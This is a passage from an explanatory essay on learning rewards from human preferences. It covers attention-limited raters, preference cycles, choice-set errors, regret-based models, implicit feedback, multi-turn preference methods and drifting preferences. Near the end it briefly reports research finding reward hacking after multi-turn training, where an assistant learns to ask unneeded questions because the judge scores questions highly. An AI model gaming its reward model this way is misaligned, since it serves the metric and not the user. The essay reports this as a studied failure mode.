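$$n \ge \frac{4\,(1 - 2 \times 0.05)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2} \approx \frac{3.2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

answers. With a gap of 1 and attention of 1, the minimum is four answers. With attention of 0.1 it is about 325, because halving the attention quadruples the number. At zero attention the answers are coin flips, and no number of them is enough. Choosing better questions helps only if people pay more attention to those questions.

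A learner that doesn't know the attention has a worse problem. The 60% preference for A over C could come from a gap of 2 and attention of 0.2, a gap of 0.4 and attention of 1, or no gap and a default of 0.4 in favour of the left-hand clip. Xing proves that if defaults can take any value, every reward function fits every set of choice probabilities perfectly. Without defaults, any rewards that put the majority's choice first in each pair will fit, so A could be worth 2 or 200.

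A second desk helps less here than it did with the laptop penalty, because the person's attention is unknown and can differ with each new pair of clips.

### Votes that don't add up

Xing looked for such cycles in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. Leaving out ties and rarely compared models left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, so no single score per model could account for it.

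Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated votes from the best-fitting scores 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached the observed level in fewer than 1% of them. But using a single score lost only about 0.001 bits per vote after allowing for chance. Counting ties as half a win for each side also weakened the result (p = 0.06).

Limited attention is one possible cause. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses another, pooling people who disagree. Suppose one person ranks the clips A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two-to-one majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Xing acknowledges that the Arena votes mix many people and many prompts, so the votes are inconsistent with a single score but don't show that limited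 attention is the cause.

A more detailed reward model does not solve the problem either. Dong and colleagues prove that a model which distinguishes more responses loses less information about each one but can expose more preference cycles, which no score can fit. In their experiments, which included ratings of jokes and sushi, an intermediate level of detail often fitted best. A household robot with one owner does not pool answers from different people, so a cycle in that owner's answers would be better evidence of uneven attention.

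### Options the person never had

A robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only one of two packets of peanuts, the expensive one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

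In the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. One of the paper's simulated people wanted short paths that avoided lava, but could demonstrate only two paths, both poor, and picked the better one. The robot compared that path with a different set, in which every alternative was shorter and crossed less lava. It concluded that the person wanted long paths through lava.

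Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors by whether the best option was available to the person and how the robot's set of options differed from the true one. They ran 24 simulations of each kind in small grids. The typical error caused no loss, because the robot still found the same best path. But in the kind just described, where the person lacked the best option and each set contained something the other didn't, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the robot's set contained all the person's options plus better ones they couldn't reach, the average loss was 0.23. When the best option was available to the person and the robot's set only added others, the error helped very slightly.

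Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that robots should favour a large choice set and check it with the person where possible. If the person does something the robot thought impossible, the robot should treat this as a sign that its model is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring in the other direction. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants the cup upright, but the controls are difficult, and their best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement infers that they like spilling coffee. More demonstrations don't help, because the person keeps showing their best attempt and seldom reveals what else they can do. If the person can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and $\beta$ is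 5, there is at most a 29% chance that they will flip it even once in 50 demonstrations.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when the person is perfectly rational, a robot that assumes the person has too many options can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few may learn nothing. Their method compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, which it generates by adding small random errors, removing some of the joystick inputs, or holding them steadier. If a demonstration spills some coffee, these alternatives spill even more, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. In a study with ten students and three tasks, the method produced more accurate rewards than assuming that people could do anything, and the students rated the resulting behaviour more highly.

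The two recommendations suit different people. Extra options in the robot's set do little harm when someone can demonstrate what they want, but otherwise they lead the robot to mistake the person's limitations for preferences. However, Jonnavittula and Losey's method could misread someone who tilts the cup slightly on purpose, since the alternatives would still make it look as if they wanted it upright. If a demonstration looks poor and the robot has no information about its user's skill, it should probably ask whether the user meant to do it that way.

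### Judging by regret

The standard model assumes that people add up the reward in each clip. Suppose the desk robot's cup is 20 steps from its destination, and each step has a reward of −0.1. One clip shows five steps towards the destination and another shows five steps away from it. Both clips total −0.5, so the model predicts that people will choose between them at random, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

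Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which behaviour falls short of the best available. If $V(s)$ is the best total reward still obtainable from situation $s$, and each action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V(s_0) - \big(R(\tau) + V(s_T)\big)$$

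At the start, the best obtainable total is −2. After five steps forward it is −1.5, so the regret is −2 − (−0.5 − 1.5) = 0. After five steps backward it is −2.5, so the regret is 1. Replacing reward with negative regret in the exponential formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks the first clip.

To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and payoffs of a delivery game, then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The average prediction error was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Converted to probabilities, the regret model typically assigned about a 57% probability to the answer a person gave, compared with 54% for summed reward. The regret model did better but still left most of the variation in the answers unexplained. One reason may be that people have to know the best behaviour before they can judge by regret, and the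 researchers deliberately made that difficult in this game.

The rewards learned with the regret model also tended to produce better policies. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than random movement when trained without that batch.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) asks what happens when people judge by regret and the robot reads their answers as reward. The potential shaping described earlier gives part of the answer. If actions have predictable results, the regret of each step, with its sign reversed, is

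$$r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

which is the true reward plus a potential. Apart from a constant that clips of equal length can't reveal, the robot therefore learns a score with the same best policy as the true reward. If results are uncertain, the score also depends on how likely each action was to succeed during training, so it could mislead a robot that later gets a slippery gripper.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the regret model to train a policy directly from human answers, without learning a reward first. Under a maximum-entropy assumption, the logarithm of the best policy's probability for an action is proportional to the action's negative regret, so the method can express the probability of each human answer in terms of the policy. On simulated robot manipulation, it matched earlier approaches that used reinforcement learning and ran 1.6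 times as fast. But it doesn't produce an explicit reward, which is a drawback for a robot whose owner may move the laptop.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to text in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. Their method, RePO, scores a step in a response partly by how the rest of the response unfolds. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another language model judges the answers, a four-billion-parameter model trained with RePO had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.1%. The same model scored 32.9% with direct preference optimization and 52.3% with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad labels. KTO did better on another test, Arena-Hard (63.9% against 60.1%), and on several sets of maths problems. The training pairs contained text from language models, and the experiments didn't examine how people form their judgements. The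 results show that the regret formula can be useful for training, but the evidence that people judge this way still comes mainly from the delivery game.

Another way to narrow the remaining gap between model and person is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of getting people to answer as a given model assumes. They showed people each clip's summed reward or regret, trained them to judge by one of these, or reworded the question. The first two brought answers close to either model, but the first requires already knowing the reward. Rewording worked only for some models in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new task, their answers stopped following one of the models, possibly because the procedure was tiring. Paid annotators might accept such training,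 but it is a lot to ask of ordinary users.

### When silence doesn't mean dislike

Assistants can also learn from what people do with their answers, such as copying them. This feedback is easy to collect, but people who like an answer often do nothing with it. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) model copying as happening only if the user both likes the answer and bothers to act.

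Suppose a user likes 80% of an assistant's factual answers and 80% of its casual replies. They copy half of the factual answers they like, but only 5% of the casual replies they like, so the assistant sees them copy 40% of its factual answers and 4% of its casual replies. If it treats every uncopied response as a failure, it will wrongly conclude that the user dislikes almost all of its casual replies, and months of further data will reinforce the mistake.

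The proposed repair, ImplicitRM, estimates two probabilities for each response: $p$, that the user likes it, and $t$, that the user would act on a response they liked. If the user doesn't copy it, the probability that they liked it anyway is

$$\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

For the casual replies this is 0.76/0.96, or 79%, so the assistant learns almost nothing from silence. For the factual answers it is 67%. ImplicitRM uses such probabilities in place of the missing labels, trains both estimates, and repeats.

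The researchers tested the correction on three collections of rated responses, hiding some of the positive ratings to imitate satisfied users who give no feedback. A model that counted missing feedback as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true labels. ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%, slightly more than the best rival method in each case. Its advantage was largest when few satisfied users gave feedback, and shrank as more of them did.

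Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if its probabilities are right, but copy data alone can't guarantee that the probabilities are right, because they determine only the product $pt$. If 80% of users like a reply and 5% of those users copy it, the copy rate is 4%, the same as if 5% like it and 80% of those copy it. Separating reward from attention poses the same difficulty. The method also assumes that every copy signals approval, so it would misread someone who copies a bad answer to show a friend how bad it is.

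### How a robot could notice

Response time might help because it is a signal separate from the choice itself. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The choices carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and by how much, but almost none about the size of the difference alone. Response times carried 0.035 bits about that size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

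This shows that timing contains information that choices lack, though not much per answer. The experiment doesn't show that timing can distinguish a small difference between options from a hidden one, because the researchers varied the size of the difference and didn't hide anything. Someone who searches in vain for a hidden difference may take as long as someone facing a tie, and someone who never suspects a difference may answer quickly.

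Using several kinds of feedback helps if they go wrong in different ways. A person who can't hold a cup level with a joystick can still pick the clip in which the cup is level. An assistant could ask a random sample of the users who gave no feedback whether they liked the response, which would separate whether users like a response from whether they bother to rate it. But a robot that multiplies the probabilities of each piece of feedback could let five misread demonstrations outweigh one correct comparison. The robot has to treat the conflict between them as evidence about its model of the person as well as about the reward.

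Fitting $\beta$ is useful when people differ in how reliably they answer. In the bar experiment, the most sensitive participant's choices responded six times as strongly to the same reward gap as the least sensitive participant's. But a single $\beta$ for each person only rescales that person's rewards, so it can't correct the ranking of the three clips, where attention varies between questions. To correct that ranking, the robot would need some questions whose reward gaps it already knows.

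If none of the robot's candidate rewards explains the answers, the best-fitting $\beta$ will be close to zero, which is a useful warning. This warning is absent when the error happens to support one of the candidates. In the example with the misleading camera angle, the wrong reward predicts 60% of the answers, so the fitted $\beta$ would look like that of a somewhat careless person.

The cycle test can catch some of these errors. With the percentages in the three-clip example, about 20 answers per pair would usually be enough to show that the log odds don't add up. But a consistent bias passes the test. If people give every brightly lit clip the same bonus, the log odds still add up, and the robot learns a reward that favors good lighting.

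When a test fails, the robot has to change what the person sees, for instance by replaying clip A from an angle that shows the laptop, because more answers to the same questions won't fix the model. In the earlier coffee study, telling people what to watch improved the learned reward, which suggests that this approach can work.

### The same test for a single question

A robot that asks once which bin the mugs belong in doesn't have to infer anything from silence, guess what the person could have demonstrated, or assume that the person adds up rewards. It still assumes that the person understood the question, was offered the right options, and answered correctly.

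The list of options can distort the answer. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) points out that standard methods overlook how people get the options they choose from. An online shop, for example, often shows customers items that a recommender system expects them to like. If a household robot shortened its list to the bins its owner had used before, each new choice would partly reflect the earlier ones. Adding "somewhere else" to the list would be an easy way to check for this distortion.

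Here too, the owner may miss a difference between the options, such as picking the left-hand bin without noticing that it is for recycling. The robot can't detect this from a single answer, because one answer fits its model of the owner whether the model is right or wrong. Three comparisons can at least contradict each other, as when the owner prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Mistakes about bins are easy to see. The owner finds the mug in the recycling and moves it. COIL's planner has no good way to use that correction, because it treats the first answer as certain. If it counted the move as a second answer, the two answers together would rule out every bin.

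Suppose the robot instead assumes that people name the wrong one of four bins 10% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other three. After the first answer, it is 90% sure of the recycling bin. When the owner moves the mug to the kitchen bin, its belief becomes 48% for each of those two bins and 2% for each of the others, so it now has a good reason to ask a second question.

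## Judging single replies or whole conversations

When a robot asks its owner a second question about the mug, it interrupts them and puts nothing away. Anyone judging only that step would rate the robot lower, because the question helps only when the robot uses the answer. The same problem arises whenever a preference concerns a whole interaction but the feedback covers a single step.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a trip without saying when or with whom. The assistant can guess and write a plan at once, or ask a question first. Here are some invented scores for how much the user likes each turn:

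| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ask first | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

People will tend to prefer the plan if they see only the first replies, and the question if they see both turns. The gap is 0.3 in both cases, so under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ they pick their favourite 57% of the time. More labels on first replies would only give the assistant stronger evidence against asking.

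Labels on the second turn may not help, because raters usually compare two replies to the same conversation so far. They might compare two plans that follow the question, or two revisions of the guessed plan. Nobody compares the 0.9 with the 0.3, so the benefit of asking never appears in the data.

A rater who judged by regret would get the first turn right, since asking has a regret of 0 and answering at once has a regret of 0.3. But they would have to predict what the user will say and how well the assistant will use it.

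### Questions that look unhelpful at first

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why language models so often guess what an ambiguous request means. They propose *double-turn* labels, where the rater answers the assistant's question, sees the assistant's next reply, and only then judges the question.

They tested the idea with simulated users who ask the same factual question but mean different things by it, such as different kinds of football. For each request, a model wrote six candidate questions. One version of the training ranked them with a reward model that had learned from 3.8 million judgements of single replies. Another ranked them by whether the assistant went on to give each user the right answer. The scores below are F1, which combines how many of the expected answers a system finds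 with how many of its own answers are right:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked as single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one turn ahead added 4 to 6 points over the single-reply ranking. This shows that single-reply judgements are poor at picking out useful questions. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that human raters prefer a presumptuous answer over a question, but this result doesn't directly show that.

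Asking every time also has a drawback. Another version could choose between asking and answering, and its training labels favoured the direct answer in a tie. It asked about 60% of the time but lost most of the improvement, with scores of 24.3, 29.1 and 24.6.

There is some evidence from real users that looking ahead helps. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) scored each reply by simulating the next few turns and judging the resulting conversations. In a study with 201 people writing documents with an assistant, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. However, the participants only used the finished assistant, and the training signal came from simulated users and automatic scores.

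### Learning from comparisons of whole conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) collect judgements only by comparing two complete conversations with the same opening. A car seller's high first price may look like a mistake until the complete conversation shows that it was part of a strategy that got a good deal.

Their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), doesn't assume that a reward function explains the judgements. If preferences can go round in cycles, there may be no best score to aim for. MTPO instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. It finds one by self-play:

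1. Before training, the system fits a preference model to labelled pairs. Given two finished conversations, the model predicts the probability that the first is better.
2. The current policy holds two conversations from the same opening.
3. The preference model compares them.
4. A second network estimates, at each turn, how likely the conversation is to win from there. A reply earns credit if it raises that chance.
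5. The policy makes such replies more probable, with a penalty for straying from the original model. The new policy then plays against itself.

In the theoretical version, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta Q(x,y)}$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a possible reply, $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\mu$ is the original model. $Q$ is the chance that the conversation will beat one by the current policy, less the penalty. The step size is $\eta$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull towards the original model.

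Suppose the trip assistant asks half the time. A conversation in which it asks will beat one of its own conversations chosen at random about 54% of the time, and one in which it answers at once will win 46% of the time. If we ignore the pull and set $\eta = 1$, one update raises the odds of asking by about 8%.

Shani and colleagues prove that these updates converge to the equilibrium when the policy is a table with an entry for every possible conversation. Their neural network version leaves out a term that keeps each policy close to the previous one, so the proof doesn't fully cover it.

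One test of MTPO used *Education Dialogue*, in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model. The teacher has to discover the student's hidden preference about how to learn, such as through class discussion, during the conversation. Gemini Ultra, a large language model, wrote the training conversations and judged them. The table shows how often another model preferred MTPO's conversations to those of each alternative. The blended version plays against a mixture of itself and the original model.

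| Rival | MTPO | Blended MTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the example conversations | 91% | 91% |
| Judgements of single replies | 61% | 65% |
| Single replies, judged after playing out each conversation | 60% | 63% |
| A reward fitted to whole conversations | 57% | 59% |

The third competing method did learn from how conversations ended, but it still performed worse. Shani and colleagues suggest that its estimates became outdated because they described how the original policy would have continued the conversation.

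Blended MTPO's advantage over single-reply training was much larger with the larger model. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, it won 72% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter model and 93% to 95% with a three-billion-parameter one (two entries in the results differ slightly). Gemini Ultra also supplied the training labels, so these figures measure how well each method matched Gemini's preferences about teaching, not whether anyone learned the topic.

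In another test, a model sold cars. MTPO learned from comparisons of complete sales and got an average price score of 58.6, about the same as a model trained directly on the price (58.4). A model trained on a reward fitted to the same kind of comparisons scored 53.2.

### Two endings from one opening

Many systems treat a conversation as one long prompt and train the assistant only on the last reply. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regressing the Relative Future* that the earlier replies then come from whichever model produced the dataset. The assistant learns to finish another model's conversations, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes in them.

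The REFUEL method has the assistant talk to a simulated user, then returns to a random turn, where the assistant writes a different reply and continues to the end. A reward model scores both complete conversations. Everything before the chosen turn is identical, so the difference between the scores estimates how much better one reply is than the other. A single estimate is rough because the user might respond differently next time, but the errors average out over many pairs.

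REFUEL then adjusts the policy so that

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right) \approx R(\tau) - R(\tau')$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies, and $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are the conversations they led to. In the trip example the difference is 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, the odds of asking should rise by a factor of $e^{0.3}$, or 1.35, so an assistant that asked half the time would now ask 57% of the time. Unlike MTPO, REFUEL doesn't need a separate network to estimate the value of each turn.

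Gao and colleagues varied both parts of the method. The figures are average win rates against the starting model over five turns, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| | Earlier turns from a dataset | Earlier turns from the assistant itself |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the last reply only | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Trains replies at every turn | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Training the model on its own conversations and accounting for later turns each added 2 to 3 points. The benefit came late in the conversation. Training on the last reply in dataset conversations gave a win rate of 60% at the first turn and 48% at the fifth, while REFUEL's win rate rose from 55% to 59%.

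REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model did better than a 70-billion-parameter model at the fourth and fifth turns, but the larger model did better at the first three and on average. Each win rate comes from 500 conversations and has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

Looking ahead can also give poor results when the training data is unsuitable. In a second experiment, the user's questions came from a dataset and didn't depend on the assistant's replies. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons on one set of problems, against 73.4% for the best alternative. A model trained at every turn on conversations from the dataset won only 34.4%.

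### One label for many turns

*MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that comparing two long conversations takes much more time and effort than comparing two replies. Common datasets therefore contain mostly single replies, or conversations that differ only in the last turn. Comparing two ten-turn conversations also yields at most one bit of information, whereas ten comparisons of single replies could yield up to ten.

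Li, Zhang and colleagues avoid the human effort by generating the comparisons. A language model writes both the user's and the assistant's turns in two versions of a conversation, and hidden instructions make every reply worse in one version. Adding 31,000 such pairs to an ordinary dataset produced a reward model that was better at choosing replies over three turns, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. But Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote the pairs, so its judgements may be biased towards replies like its own. The reward model also learns mainly about the kinds of fault that the hidden instructions produce.

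The learner then has to divide the single label among the turns. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* describes a common approach, which is to copy the final score onto every turn. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) objects that a useful question, a mistake and the later repair all get the same credit. If every attempt at a task ends with the same score, the learner gets no signal. The paper proposes adding credit based on the user's next reaction.

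Copying the score can still work on average, because a good question will appear in more good conversations than bad ones, but it takes more data. Suppose each turn's score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. In a ten-turn conversation, the other nine turns have a combined standard deviation of 0.9, so detecting the effect of one good question takes about nine times as many conversations as it would if only one other turn varied.

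Branching into two replies at every turn would isolate the effect of each reply, but a ten-turn conversation would then have 1,024 endings. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional support conversations, avoids this branching by combining a score for each reply with an estimate of everything that follows it. *VETTA* (2026) estimates the value of each turn and then, separately, the value of the word choices within it.

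*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares stretches of conversation. It finds the turn where a conversation went wrong, generates five new continuations from there, and keeps the best one if it improves on the original. It then trains on the few turns responsible for the improvement, paired with the same number from the failed conversation, so the model isn't penalized for pleasantries and other harmless turns in the failed conversation.

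The tests used simulated social tasks such as negotiation, and GPT-4o scored how well each agent achieved its goal, out of 10. When the agent talked to a copy of itself, agents trained on single turns scored 7.95, those trained on whole conversations 8.29, and those trained on stretches of conversation 8.56. With GPT-4o as the partner, the scores were closer together, at 7.80, 8.02 and 8.13. GPT-4o also located the errors and chose the stretches, so the method needs a judge that can do both.

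Another option is to reward each reply according to how the conversation is predicted to end. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) uses logged conversations to fit a model that predicts the final result from the conversation so far and a proposed reply. It then uses this prediction as the reward in ordinary single-reply training. If each of the new policy's replies is on average at least as good as the old policy's, assuming the old policy writes the later replies, then using the new policy for the first turn can't lower the expected result. The same is true of using it for the second turn as well, and so on until the new policy writes every reply.

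This method did better than training each turn for its immediate reward in five of six simulated negotiations. The largest gain was from 0.58 to 0.70 on a score that combined the quality of the deal with speed. The agents learned to ask about the other side's priorities and to give way on what mattered less to themselves, although nobody had labelled either tactic. However, a deal has a measurable value, while a preference about teaching style would still require somebody to rate how the conversation ended.

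### Comparing single moments over the long run

Judgements of single steps can also support long-term planning if the learner uses them differently. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) compare moments, where a moment is a situation together with the action taken in it. The two moments can come from different points in different trajectories. A policy $\pi$ is optimal if, for every other policy $\pi'$,

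$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi,\; m' \sim \pi'}\big[M(m, m')\big] \ge 0$$

Here $m$ and $m'$ are random moments from the long-run behaviour of the two policies, $M(m, m')$ is how strongly the person prefers $m$ to $m'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average.

In the trip example, there are four ways to pair a turn from the conversation that includes the question with a turn from the one that doesn't. The differences are −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and average 0.15 in favour of asking. Single-step judgements therefore give the right result, because raters now compare the 0.9 with the 0.3. But they have to decide how much better a late reply in one conversation is than an early reply in another, which may be harder than choosing between two replies to the same message.

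Earlier theory for such preferences assumed a fixed end point, while this version also covers interactions that continue indefinitely. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the best policy needs only the current situation, not the history. This result matters less for conversations, where the current situation usually includes the whole transcript.

The Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI) algorithm scores each moment by comparing it with moments from the policy's recent behaviour. It then treats these scores as rewards, so it can estimate long-term value in the usual way.

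HPI was compared with SPPO, which gets one judgement per trajectory, on 13 simulated robot tasks, most lasting up to 2,048 steps. On the 11 standard tasks, HPI learned significantly faster on six and slower on one. It also learned faster on the other two tasks, which had cyclic preferences. In one of these, the preferences for a walking robot ranked height above speed, speed above stability, and stability above height.

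The preferences in these tests came directly from the task's rules. When the algorithms had to learn a preference model from 100,000 comparisons, HPI was faster on eight standard tasks, slower on one, and again faster on both cyclic tasks. In another test, averaging the judgements over longer stretches usually made learning worse.

These results favour single-step labels when each step can be judged on its own. A program can measure a walking robot's speed at any moment, and nothing that happens later changes how fast the robot was moving. A clarifying question can't be judged on its own in this way, so the results don't conflict with those from Education Dialogue.

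### Choosing what to show the rater

The better label therefore depends on what the rater can see. A rater can see at once that a cup has tilted or a reply gets a fact wrong, and labelling that step avoids having to divide credit among several steps. The agent can still plan ahead, as long as the labels put different steps on a common scale. If the value of a step depends on how the user responds, the experiments suggest that it is better to show the rater what happened next.

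For long conversations, a reasonable compromise is to show two continuations of the same opening, as REFUEL does for its reward model. *DynSess* (2026), a method for role-playing characters, also compares segments of several turns that share an opening. The rater has less to read than with two unrelated conversations, and differences between the endings are easier to trace to a particular reply. However, language models or reward models judged the conversations in these experiments, so the results don't show how tiring the comparisons would be for people.

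Judging the whole conversation also doesn't stop an assistant from exploiting the judge. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found some of the same tricks after multi-turn training as after single-turn training, including asking several questions in one reply. If an assistant has learned that questions score well, it may keep asking them even when it doesn't need the answers.

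The desk robot's deliveries are easier to compare, because each one takes perhaps half a minute. Its owner can watch two from start to finish, including the part where the robot puts the cup down to move the laptop, and say which was better.

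## Preferences that change while they are being learned

The owner who says today that the detour was better may prefer the straight route next month, perhaps after buying a waterproof cover for the laptop. The main frameworks don't allow for this. Jeon and colleagues explain all the feedback with a single reward function, so an answer from last year counts as much as one from today. Vats and colleagues acknowledge that COIL assumes preferences never change.

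After 20 answers from the person who is right 70% of the time, the true reward leads by 8 answers on average, which gives it odds of almost 900 to one. If the person's preference then reverses, each new answer lowers the lead by 0.4 on average. The robot needs about 20 more answers to return to even odds, and another 10 before it assigns a 97% probability to the new preference.

A robot that asked once about the bin doesn't notice a change at all unless it asks again or somebody corrects it. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested this with agents that fetched and put away objects for 40 simulated people and shopped for 20 others. The agents practised, the researchers changed everyone's preferences, and the agents practised again. These are the success rates in a test after each round of practice:

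| Agent | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks first, ignores corrections | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Never asks, learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions before acting ended up performing worse than one with no memory. Once its notes looked complete, it stopped asking and kept acting on old answers. It improved in the shopping tasks but still finished well behind the agents that learned from corrections.

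Liang and colleagues also prove that if an agent is confident in its memory and never uses corrections, its mistakes grow in proportion to the number of tasks. An agent that updates after the first mistake makes about one mistake per change of preference. The proof covers agents that ask only when unsure, so it doesn't rule out asking again on a schedule.

Suppose there is a 1% chance before each mug that the owner has changed their mind about the bin. Under COIL's costs, asking again before every sixth mug is about the best schedule, with an average cost per mug of 3.3 for questions and 2.5 for misplaced mugs. If the owner corrects every mistake, waiting for corrections reduces the total to about 1 per mug. But this relies on the owner noticing mistakes, and a mistake with someone's medicine could harm them before it is corrected.

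### Forgetting and its cost

A robot that learns from many answers can recover faster from a change in preference by giving old answers less weight. If it multiplies its lead by 0.9 before adding each new answer, then after a reversal at the twentieth answer it returns to even odds in about 6 answers instead of 20. But if the preference never changes, the lead levels off at an average of 4, or 97% confidence, and careless answers alone will still put the wrong reward ahead about 4% of the time.

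*Controllable AI* (2026) describes research that applied this kind of down-weighting to language models. As preferences drifted, the method's lost reward stayed within a proven bound, while standard direct preference optimization got worse.

When only one preference has changed, discounting all past evidence equally wastes evidence that still holds. Someone who buys a laptop cover, for example, still wants the robot to hold the mug by the handle. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a system that forgets selectively. The system picks one of several responses for a user and receives a rating for that response only. Like many such systems, it tracks how much evidence it has about each combination of features and explores where it has little. Normally this evidence only accumulates, so the system stops exploring combinations once it has enough evidence about them. When a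 prediction is worse than the recent average for that user, PEARL restores some uncertainty about only the features involved in that prediction, in proportion to the squared error.

The paper proves that no fixed amount of exploration suits both users whose preferences are stable and users whose preferences change. Trying alternatives wastes effort when preferences are stable, but a system that never tries them recovers more slowly after a change. PEARL therefore explores more with users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly.

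The tests used ratings that 1,500 people had given to responses from 21 language models, and simulated changes in preference. Under moderate drift, PEARL's average rating on a 100-point scale was 4.0 points higher than that of a system that learned but always chose the option it currently ranked highest. It was 3 to 10 points higher than with methods that forget everything evenly. When preferences were stable, PEARL did about as well as the system that always chose its highest-ranked option. A model that stopped learning scored 48.0 under drift, below the 53.7 for picking responses at random.

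### How often people change their answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured changes in real people's answers. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which patient in each pair should get a kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. Over up to two weeks, 404 participants completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were least consistent when both patients had several points in their favour.

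This figure includes slips and differences within a single session, so it isn't a rate of preference change. Better evidence of change comes from models the researchers fitted separately to each of a person's sessions. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the least consistent participants, a model trained on one session usually predicted later answers less and less well.

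Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that a system should follow the first kind of change but perhaps not the second, and that it can't tell which occurred from the choices alone. The choices were also hypothetical and spanned only days, so they are weak evidence of how often someone changes their mind about mugs over a year.

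A robot can allow for both mistaken answers and changes in preference by including each in its model. Suppose there are two bins, the owner names the wrong one 10% of the time, and the owner's preference has a 1% chance of changing before each answer. If the robot was certain of the old preference, one contradictory answer raises the probability of a change to only 8%. A second in a row raises it to about 48%. The robot would therefore do better to ask again after a surprising answer than to switch bins immediately.

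### People who are still learning what they like

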